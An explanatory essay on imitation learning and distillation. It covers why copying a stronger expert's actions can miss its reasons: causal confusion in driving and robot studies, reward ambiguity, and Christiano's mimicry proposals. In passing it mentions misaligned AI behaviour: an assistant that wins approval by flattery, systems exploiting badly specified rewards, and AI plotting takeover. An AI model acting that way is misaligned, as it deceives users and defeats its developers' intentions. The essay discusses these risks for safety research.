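# Whether AI systems can safely imitate a stronger system without understanding its reasons

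## What does it mean to copy a stronger system without its reasons?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to reproduce the recorded behaviour of another system or a person. The source of the behaviour is called the expert and the system in training is called the imitator, though language model researchers call them the teacher and the student. The expert is usually better at the task, and the record may not show much of what makes it better.

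A chess engine picks its moves by searching through possible continuations. In some position, it might give up its queen, its strongest piece, because its search has found a way to force checkmate nine moves later, whatever the opponent plays. The training record contains the position and the move, but not the alternatives the engine examined and rejected, or the checkmate at the end. An imitator trained on millions of such records might learn to give up its queen here, but it might also learn to do so in similar-looking positions where there is no forced win and it just loses the queen.

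### Where developers use it

In 2026, this kind of copying is most common in making language models. Developers train a smaller or newer model on the output of a stronger one, a process they call distillation. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, describes it for lay readers as letting the more powerful model do the heavy lifting. Distillation has also become a trade policy issue. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models to train domestic rivals. Such developers can see the stronger model's answers but not its internal workings.

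The expert can be several models instead of one large one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes several recent systems that learned from a group of specialists, each strong in a field such as mathematics or coding, including DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from earlier versions of itself, each picked because it did well in a particular domain.

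Robots learn by imitation for a different reason. Showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing a formula for doing it well, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that letting a robot experiment freely can be costly or unsafe. Many current robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations collected across many robots as one source of experience for such systems. Cars have been trained this way the longest. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van, and developers of driving systems still train on logs of human driving.

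Some proposals for building safe AI also rely on imitation. In iterated amplification, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, and developers then train a new assistant to imitate the team's answers. Other proposals would have a powerful system do only what a careful human would do in its place. Supporters of both approaches hope that a system that copies a trusted expert will pick up the expert's good conduct along with the skill.

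### Policies, demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, written π(a | s). Gammelli and colleagues point out that a policy can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve an explicit search. The definition therefore doesn't depend on how the probabilities are computed. An engine that examines a million continuations and a network that doesn't search have the same policy if they give the same probabilities in every position.

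A demonstration is a recorded situation together with the action the expert took in it. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the field uses demonstrations because nobody can read a policy directly out of a human being. With enough demonstrations, one can estimate how often the expert chose each action in a given situation, but this counting gives no estimate for situations that never came up.

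Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from such a record. It treats the demonstrations as ordinary training examples, with the situation as the question and the expert's action as the right answer, and adjusts the imitator's policy π to

maximise Σ log π(a | s), summed over all demonstrations (s, a).

For each demonstration, behavioural cloning takes the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's action. It then adds up the results and changes the imitator to raise the total. The probability of the whole record is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood estimation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats behavioural cloning this way, choosing from a set of candidate policies the one that makes the expert's record most probable.

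*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines surprise as the negative logarithm of a probability. An event with probability 0.8 has a surprise of about 0.22, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.61. If an untrained imitator gave the queen sacrifice a probability of 0.01, its surprise at that demonstration would be high, and training would push it hard to raise the move's probability. The formula uses only the probability that the imitator gives the action in that situation, so an imitator that has worked out the forced win scores the same as one that has picked up on the arrangement of the pawns if both give the move the same probability.

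### Measuring how far two policies differ

To say how close a copy is, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

summed over the outcomes x. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Santana describes it as the information lost when Q stands in for P. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer. With the expert as P and the imitator as Q it is the forward KL divergence; with the imitator first it is the reverse.

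Suppose only two moves are worth considering, the queen sacrifice and a quiet retreat. The table gives two cases, with natural logarithms.

| Expert (sacrifice / retreat) | Imitator (sacrifice / retreat) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the upper row, the imitator plays the retreat half the time, although the expert almost never does. Forward KL weights each move by how often the expert plays it, so the retreat adds little to the sum. Reverse KL weights each move by how often the imitator plays it, so the retreat contributes 0.5 × log(0.50 / 0.01), or about 1.96, and the other term lowers the total to 1.61. In the lower row, the expert plays each move half the time, but the imitator almost never plays one of them. Forward KL is larger here because the neglected move makes up half of the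 expert's play.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as penalising the student for placing probability where the teacher places little. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters in practice when the imitator is too simple to match the expert exactly. Song and Zheng construct a case in which the expert's distribution has two separate humps and the imitator can form only one. Minimising forward KL gives a broad hump that covers both and puts substantial probability in the gap between them, while minimising reverse KL gives a narrow hump on one of the two. If the humps represent steering left and steering right around an obstacle, the gap represents steering into it. Reverse KL avoids the gap, but the imitator may lose a kind of behaviour that the expert used half the time.

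### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation covers any training of one model on the outputs of another. In its classical form, the imitator learns from the expert's whole set of probabilities instead of the single action it took. The engine's record might then show 0.90 for the sacrifice, 0.08 for a rook move and very little for the rest. This adds the expert's second choice and how close it came, but still leaves out the reasons for its preferences. Song and Zheng show that the usual training loss for this method is the sum of the entropy of the expert's probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the expert is, and the forward KL divergence. The imitator cannot affect the entropy, so lowering the loss means lowering forward KL. Behavioural cloning also aims to lower forward KL, but uses less information because it learns from one sampled action at a time.

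Often the developer has only the expert's text, so the imitator learns to predict that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Distillation then becomes behavioural cloning, with the expert's sentences as the demonstrations.

Both methods train the imitator on situations that the expert reached. In use, however, a language model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng give the example of a mathematical solution in which the imitator takes a wrong step, after which the expert's original solution no longer shows how to continue. On-policy distillation responds to this problem by having the imitator produce the training text. The expert gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point, and training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities, usually measured by reverse KL. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*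 (2026) describes the imitator as determining where the supervision takes place and the expert as supplying the target probabilities there.

A common version considers only the token the imitator chose, divides the expert's probability for that token by the imitator's, and takes the natural logarithm. If the expert gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the imitator 0.1, the result is about +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the expert gives it 0.01 and the imitator 0.5, the result is about −3.91 and training makes the token less likely, without showing what the imitator should have written instead. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* uses a somewhat richer method, comparing the two models on the 16 tokens the imitator ranks highest, but this still does not directly raise the probability of a token that the expert favours and the imitator ranks seventeenth.

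*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* treats on-policy distillation as a form of reinforcement learning, the other main way of training a policy. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it expects over time. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The program needs no demonstrations, and it can find moves that no expert ever played. But someone has to specify the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that a system can exploit a badly specified reward in ways its designers never intended. In on-policy distillation, the reward comes from the expert's probabilities, so it measures agreement with the expert, which matches success only to the extent that the expert is right.

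### Ways of being stronger

An expert can be stronger than its imitator in three largely unrelated ways. It may have more ability or computation, as when a chess engine searches nine moves ahead and a network that has to answer at once cannot. It may have more information about the particular case, like a poker player who can see the other hands or a driver who heard on the radio that the bridge is closed. Chess players can't have this advantage because both see the whole board. Or the expert may have more general knowledge of the subject. For example, some chess engines consult stored tables that give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left.

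Language-model training cleanly separates an advantage in information from an advantage in computation. In what Song and Zheng call on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student are versions of the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the solution or some feedback. They call this information privileged because the student will not normally have it when deployed. Making the student larger would not supply the missing information, whereas extra computation might well help an imitator whose expert only searched further. Many real experts are stronger in several ways at once, and a record of their actions does not show which advantage led to which action.

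### What counts as a reason

An expert's reasons are whatever produced its action, including at least the computation it ran, the facts it relied on, and the aim the action served. For a chess engine, the computation is a search through a tree of moves and replies. The facts might be that the enemy king has no square to flee to and that the only defending rook cannot leave its rank. The aim is to win the game.

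A system can share one of these with the stronger system without sharing the others. A network might recognise that the king is trapped, and so rely on the right fact, without searching at all. It might also run its own search but with a different aim. An engine built to win and an engine built to win in as few moves as possible could both give up the queen here, then choose different moves in a later position that offers a slow, certain win and a quick, risky one.

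Gammelli and colleagues give a driving example in which the imitator misses the expert's aim. An expert shows a robot how to cross a city quickly, preferring roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. Behavioural cloning may instead teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction. That learned turn is no help at a junction the expert never visited, where the preference would still be useful.

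Copying without understanding means matching the expert's actions while lacking some or all of the reasoning behind them. How much this matters depends on which part is missing. An imitator that lacks a chess engine's search will sometimes misjudge a sacrifice, while one that has the search but a different aim may play very well towards the wrong goal.

### What safe means

Gao and colleagues define safety in robotics as keeping risks within stated limits, and distinguish it from robustness, the ability to keep performing a task despite disturbances. A system that copies another faces different kinds of risk.

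Ordinary errors are the frequent, mostly minor ways in which a copy does worse than its expert, such as a weaker move, a clumsy sentence, or a grip that needs a second try. Averages capture these errors well but can hide rare severe ones. An imitator that makes ten driving decisions a second and agrees with its expert on 999 in every 1,000 will differ from the expert about once every 100 seconds. Most of these differences may be braking slightly late, but the agreement rate would be the same if one in a hundred thousand of them were a turn into oncoming traffic.

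Misalignment is a separate danger from lack of skill. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users do not want, and it can do this skillfully. For example, an assistant that has learned to win approval by flattery may be very good at it. More training of the usual kind tends to reduce errors of skill, but it can make a misaligned system more effective at this unwanted behavior.

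An imitator can fail in familiar situations, which resemble the demonstrations, or in new ones. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. An imitator can cause this shift itself when one bad move takes it into a position that the stronger system would never have reached. Developers commonly test an imitator on demonstrations held back from its training. A good score is evidence that the imitator makes few ordinary errors in familiar situations. It is much weaker evidence that the imitator will avoid rare disasters, and an aim that affects behavior only in new situations would not change the score.

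## Can behaviour alone show why the expert acted?

Any record of an expert's actions is finite, and more than one set of reasons will fit it. Philosophers argued about the most extreme version of this problem long before anyone trained a network on demonstrations.

### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in his *Philosophical Investigations*, and most later discussion follows a 1982 book about him by Saul Kripke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the example of a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits her past usage is 5. Kripke himself calls the suggestion "absolutely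 wild", but her past answers cannot refute it because every sum she has done fits both plus and quus.

Acting in accordance with a rule is different from following it. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 acts in accordance with "add 2", but also with "add 2 until you reach 10, then add 3". To follow "add 2", she has to be guided by that rule about what she should write next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the commonsense view that, for every word we use, we have grasped a specific rule that determines how we ought to use the word in future. Behavioural cloning scores only how well the imitator's actions match the recorded ones, so it rewards acting in accordance with the expert's rule, whether or not the imitator follows that rule.

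The best-known reply to Kripke is that the missing fact is a disposition. The person meant plus because she would have given the sum if anyone had asked. Kripke's sceptic answers that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and one can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, and on a simple dispositional account she is correctly computing some other function. Other philosophers think the puzzle rests on a misreading of Wittgenstein. According to *Rule Following*, an encyclopedia article, Baker and Hacker argued in 1984 that he never meant to produce a paradox and was exposing the oversimplifications that make rule-following look puzzling.

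Kripke's sceptic argues that there is no fact about which rule a person follows, even for an observer who knows everything about her mind. An imitator faces a much more modest problem. A chess engine has a program, and an engineer can read it and see that it searches for checkmate, but the record of its moves doesn't include the program. The dispositional reply is more useful here than in philosophy, because a developer who has the expert on a computer can give it 68 + 57 and see what it answers.

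### Different rewards, same best policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer an expert's aim from its behaviour, by looking for a reward that would make the expert's policy a good one. More than one reward always fits. For example, doubling every reward does not change which actions are best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family of equivalent rewards. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the system moves from s to a new situation s′, add

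γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less for each step it is delayed. This addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Whatever the system gains in potential by entering a situation, it loses again by leaving it, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting situation is left over, and that is the same for every policy.

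Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching its destination. It can cross a bridge and arrive on its second move, or stop at a café first and arrive on its third. Suppose also that the café has a potential of 20 and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

| Route | Points for delivery | Points from the potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, destination | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
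| Café, bridge, destination | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 | 8.1 |

Entering the café earns 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. Leaving on the next move loses 20 points, or 18 after discounting. Staying there forever doesn't help either, because each further move loses 2 points, and these losses also add up to 18 after discounting. A robot trained on the new reward therefore still goes straight over the bridge, even though anyone who read that reward as a description of the robot's aims would think it strongly preferred to be in the café.

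Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. An observer who has watched the robot in only one city can rule out fewer rewards. For instance, if the city has no tunnels, a robot with a strong aversion to tunnels would behave there exactly as it would without that aversion.

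### Bad aims or bad planning

The delivery example assumes that the robot plans perfectly, but real experts make mistakes, and people often repeat the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore split an expert into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. They assume that the observer already knows the expert's whole policy, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

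For the chess engine that gives up its queen, at least four descriptions work:

| What the engine wants | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| To win | It takes the move its search rates best for this aim |
| To lose | It takes the move its search rates worst for this aim |
| To make exactly the moves it does make | It takes whatever earns most right now |
| Nothing | It makes the same moves whatever the reward is |

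All four predict the queen sacrifice, and they agree about every other move in every possible position.

Choosing the simplest description is not enough to distinguish an aim from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no matching pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two rows of the table need little more than the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a description can be. The description of an engine that tries to lose is the description of one that tries to win with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple.

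Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, on informal grounds, that a sensible description of a human would be much more complex than the silly ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to contain many facts of this kind. The conjecture is less convincing for a chess engine, whose search program may itself be the shortest description of its moves. In that case the sensible and silly descriptions would be about equally complex, so complexity still wouldn't help in choosing between them. All these comparisons also depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

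People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. A machine that infers aims would need some such assumptions built in. If it acts on the wrong reward, the results could be very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, there is some reward under which the policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

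A system can copy the engine's moves without determining whether the engine's goal is to win or lose. But it still has to learn what the moves depend on, and it can make a similar mistake about that.

### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake only when the light is on.

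Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row. The brake light lags one frame behind, so it is on for the last 19 of these frames and for one frame afterwards. The rule "brake when the light is on" then matches the driver in 998 of the 1,000 frames. It is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after braking ends. But if the network drives by this rule, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

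This is causal confusion, in which an imitator bases its action on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it. The extra information makes the imitator worse because it offers an easy way to predict the driver's actions. Recognising a lamp is much easier than recognising a pedestrian who is about to step into the road.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard tasks: driving a car that has to rock its way up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. In each task, one imitator received the ordinary input and another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators predicted demonstrations held back from training almost perfectly. Those with the ordinary input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations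 grew, while those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra number predicted the expert better but played worse.

In measurements on MountainCar, the previous action, a false cause, carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so an imitator that ranked its inputs by how well they predict the expert would put the false cause above one of the true ones.

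De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a separate driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment used two networks, and only one received the car's recent path as input.

| Measure | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
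| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The margins of error on the collision figures (±5.72 and ±2.55) are too wide to conclude that history doubles the number of crashes, but the network that was worse at predicting the driver did better on all three driving measures.

A car's history shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. An imitator that sees this history can learn to repeat the previous action, a failure that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe the related inertia problem, in which a driving policy that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is nearly always right in the recordings, because a car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames and pulls away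 in only one. But an imitator that has learned this may stay stopped when the light turns green.

Guo and colleagues also mention earlier work that rejects this diagnosis and attributes the failure to distribution shift, arguing that the imitator's actions affect what it sees next. The two explanations overlap. The brake light misleads the network only because the network controls the light once it is driving.

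De Haan and colleagues base their fix on intervention. Switching the light on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake, but no ordinary recording includes this test. They first train a single network that can work with any selection of its inputs hidden. With 14 inputs there are 16,384 possible selections, each representing a different guess about what the expert was responding to. They then test the guesses, either by letting the network act on them and seeing which ones score well, or by asking the expert what it would do in situations where the guesses disagree most.

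On MountainCar and Hopper, letting the network act identified the true causes after a few dozen trial runs. Asking the expert also worked on these two tasks but failed on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points. Letting the network act requires a score, which the demonstrations don't provide, and can be dangerous outside a simulator. Both methods need inputs that separate the true causes from the false ones. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs together in MountainCar, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The researchers tested both methods only on tasks where they had planted the false cause themselves.

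### Driving systems and robots in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have the same weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) finds that the usual design for driving networks lets the planner rely on the car's own motion instead of the scene outside. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites Diffusion Planner, which loses nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving when given additional information about the car's state. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that systems trained by imitation generally do well on recorded driving but much worse when they control the car, and attributes this to causal confusion. Its own method beat earlier systems on a difficult simulated benchmark, but its success rate was still only 48.64%.

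Guo and colleagues found an especially clear case in robotics. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If the model would turn a joint to 30 degrees and the operator turns it to 34, the module should learn to add 4 degrees.

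A correction module that also receives the model's intended action can take a shortcut. The correction is 34 − 30, so the module can produce the −30 by copying its input with a minus sign. It then has to learn the 34, which is the operator's whole action, from a small number of corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that training the module this way is equivalent to training a new imitator from scratch. In a simulated task of sticking a soft pad onto a target area, the original model succeeded 57.5% of the time, the model with the correction module 95.0%, and the model with a module that also received the intended action 40.0%. These figures come from a small number of trials, but the gap is large. More data would not remove the shortcut, because copying the input is an exact solution to the training problem.

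A different problem is that robots given spoken or written instructions can ignore them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked three models trained on a collection of over a million robot recordings to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers also trained π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they paired one task's instruction with the other task's camera angle, π0 tended to do the task it had learned from that angle.

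### Is the ambiguity harmless?

Arguably, the difference between the possible reasons doesn't matter until they lead to different actions. Someone who means quus by "plus" adds correctly as long as the numbers are small. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

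The reply is correct for some ambiguities. The café's potential cannot change the delivery robot's best route, whatever the street plan, provided that trips end only at the destination. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) develops this idea into a way to check whether the ambiguity in a given kind of data matters for a given use. The answer can change with the use. If a developer gave the café reward to a robot that could end its trip at any stop, the robot could collect 18 points at the café without later losing them. A delivery earns only 9 points, so the robot would drive to the café and stay there.

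The reply works less well for the brake light. Different reasons can lead to different actions even in ordinary situations, where people are less likely to be on their guard. The network with the dashboard, for example, fails at the first pedestrian on an ordinary street. Testing it on held-back recordings would have given little warning, because the driver's braking and the light go together in those recordings too. In Pong and in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, the worse imitator scored better on this kind of test. To rely on the reply, a developer would have to know that the possible reasons lead to the same action in every situation the imitator will meet, including those it causes itself.

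### What narrows the possibilities

Varied demonstrations help if they vary the right things. Xing and colleagues work out how strongly two features, such as camera angle and task, go together in a collection made of two parts that share neither angles nor tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer is

4 / (C + 4),

where C measures the variety within the parts, by adding up the entropies of the angles and tasks in each. If each part has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle gives away the task completely. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each part, C is 8 and the result is one third. The formula assumes that angles and tasks vary independently within each part.

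Letting parts of the training data overlap also helps. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both of the camera angles they had used with π0. π0's score for following the wrong cue fell from 0.6 to 0, and its success rate on the mismatched instructions rose from 0.2 to 0.75. Using software to generate views from the other camera had a smaller effect, with a cue score of 0.15 and a success rate of 0.55. But more variety can also make things worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, each new angle became another reliable clue to the task, and the success rate of another model, MiniVLA, dropped to zero.

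Interventions can separate reasons that the recordings never will, and they can be used to test the finished imitator as well as the expert. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) edited videos of the moments before traffic accidents to remove the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background. They then checked whether people and small vision-language models changed their decision to stop, slow down or keep going. People mostly changed their decision when the cause disappeared. The models usually showed no such pattern. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision 45.7% of the time when the cause disappeared, 45.7% when an irrelevant object did, and 45.8% when only background did. These rates suggest that almost any edit can change the model's decision, so the test doesn't show what the model relies on. They are still evidence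 against the idea that it had identified the danger. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may do better.

When the demonstrations fit more than one explanation of the expert's actions, the imitator's own tendencies determine which one it learns. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) explains that a network can prefer a misleading feature to the true cause because the feature is easier to learn, even when the true cause predicts the right action better. Which features are easier to learn varies from one network to another. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. π0 did the task that matched the angle, instead of the one it had been given, 99% of the time,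 and its successor π0.5 did so every time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, though it completed the task it had been given only 10% of the time. General ability did not predict which models would avoid this error. The vision-language model in the comparison that scored best on standard benchmarks produced a robot that often followed the camera angle.

Developers can change these tendencies. Some add a written motive to the demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues instead make the camera angle harder to use. They train a second network to predict the task from the robot model's visual features, while training the robot model to change those features so that the prediction is harder. The written instruction then becomes a more reliable guide than the camera angle. With this method, π0 stopped following the camera angle, and its success rate with the angles swapped rose from 0 to 48%.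 For π0.5, one of three training runs still followed the angle about 90% of the time, and its success rate on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

The method works only if someone has already decided that the instruction, not the camera angle, should determine the task. The demonstrations cannot show which one should, because the instruction and the camera angle indicate the same task in every demonstration.

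## What does an imitator do when the expert can do more or knows more?

The imitators in the driving and robot experiments could have behaved like their experts if they had picked up on the right features. Other imitators may be unable to match their expert, because the expert does something they can't do or acts on a fact they can't observe. Training still produces a policy, but it can be much worse than the best one the imitator could have followed.

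### Stacking blocks

In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The idea appealed to him because such a system would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. But machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, so most could not copy a person exactly. Christiano argues that the closest copy they can manage may be useless. His main concern was iterated amplification, in which the expert is a person assisted by many AI systems.

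In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also let the pile collapse in almost exactly the way the person does. The developer would presumably like the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never demonstrates that.

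Suppose the robot's only choice is how often to fail. The table compares three policies.

| Robot fails | Reverse KL (nats) | Chance of doing the same as the person | Log-probability of 5 recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.0 | 5% | 0 |
| Half the time | Infinite | 2.5% | −3.5 |
| 5% of the time | Infinite | 0.25% | −15.0 |

If the robot always fails, reverse KL has only one term, 1 × log(1 / 0.05), or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing that. The robot that always fails is therefore the best copy on every measure in the table.

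The last column shows what behavioural cloning would favour. About 95 of the 100 recorded trials are fast stacks, which the robot cannot produce under any policy, so the whole record strictly has a probability of zero in all three cases. But if the training software assigns a tiny fixed probability to anything the robot can't do, the fast stacks lower every policy's likelihood equally. Only the five or so failures then affect the comparison, so cloning favours a robot that always fails, because that policy makes the failures most probable.

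This arithmetic treats a slow stack as completely different from a fast one. A measure that ignored speed would favour a robot that stacks the blocks 95% of the time. But someone has to decide to ignore speed, because the recordings don't show that only the tower matters. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as a person's rating of its actions, instead of imitating. This brings back the risk that the system will exploit a badly specified reward.

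### Meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the expert should make itself easier to copy. In his setup, Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that guesses which of them did the work. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must still complete the task every time.

If the task is stacking blocks, Eva can at first recognise Hugh by his speed. Hugh learns this and slows down to 10 seconds. He also makes sure the pile never collapses, so Arthur can no longer pass for him by failing. Arthur can then look like Hugh only by stacking the blocks in 10 seconds, which is what the developer wanted.

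Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives another example, from a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI system cannot learn to do. Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human. A system trained to fool her may then try to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. Christiano proposes that the human look at what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

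This method can teach Arthur any task within what Christiano calls the intersection of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, meaning tasks that both can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. More exactly, a task is outside the intersection if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two groups, where Hugh can't do any in the first and Arthur can't do any in the second. The intersection can be much weaker than either of them. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it includes no way of moving.

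Christiano sees a safety advantage in having only Hugh choose actions for their effects on the world. Arthur just tries to win a guessing game, and a disastrous action would be a good clue that Arthur was responsible. But Eva must be able to tell success from failure, or Arthur could pass off bad work as good. Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know what gives him away, and for complicated tasks he may need AI assistants to help him imitate Arthur. Because all this takes a lot of human work, Christiano suggests consulting Hugh in only a small share of cases once the system is in use, with Arthur always acting as if Hugh might be consulted.

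Researchers already do something similar informally. Christiano points out that they tend to choose tasks current systems can do, and to demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

### What a good predictor would learn

The AI researcher Michael Cohen didn't see why a good predictor would end up like the robot. In a discussion of his proposal, *Just Imitate Humans?*, he accepted that an imitator could fail in this way if it had too little data or predicted badly. Otherwise, he argued, it would learn whatever human abilities it could. He thought that asking the imitator to simply solve the task amounted to wishing for safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if anyone had it. He also thought that meeting halfway would do no better than ordinary imitation.

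Cohen's proposal assumes that the policies the imitator chooses among include the human's own. The robot violates this assumption because none of its policies stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. It might predict the person's movements perfectly but have an arm too slow to make them. His reply is stronger for language models, where predicting the next word and producing it are the same task, but a language model can still be too small to predict its expert well.

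Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out what can happen when no available policy matches the expert. They measure the difference between two distributions over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

summed over all possible sequences x. This limits how bad the copy can be. If the quality of a sequence is a number between 0 and 1, the imitator's average quality is at most D below the expert's.

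When the expert's policy is among N candidates, a result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* applies. With n demonstrations, behavioural cloning achieves

D² ≤ 2 log(N / δ) / n

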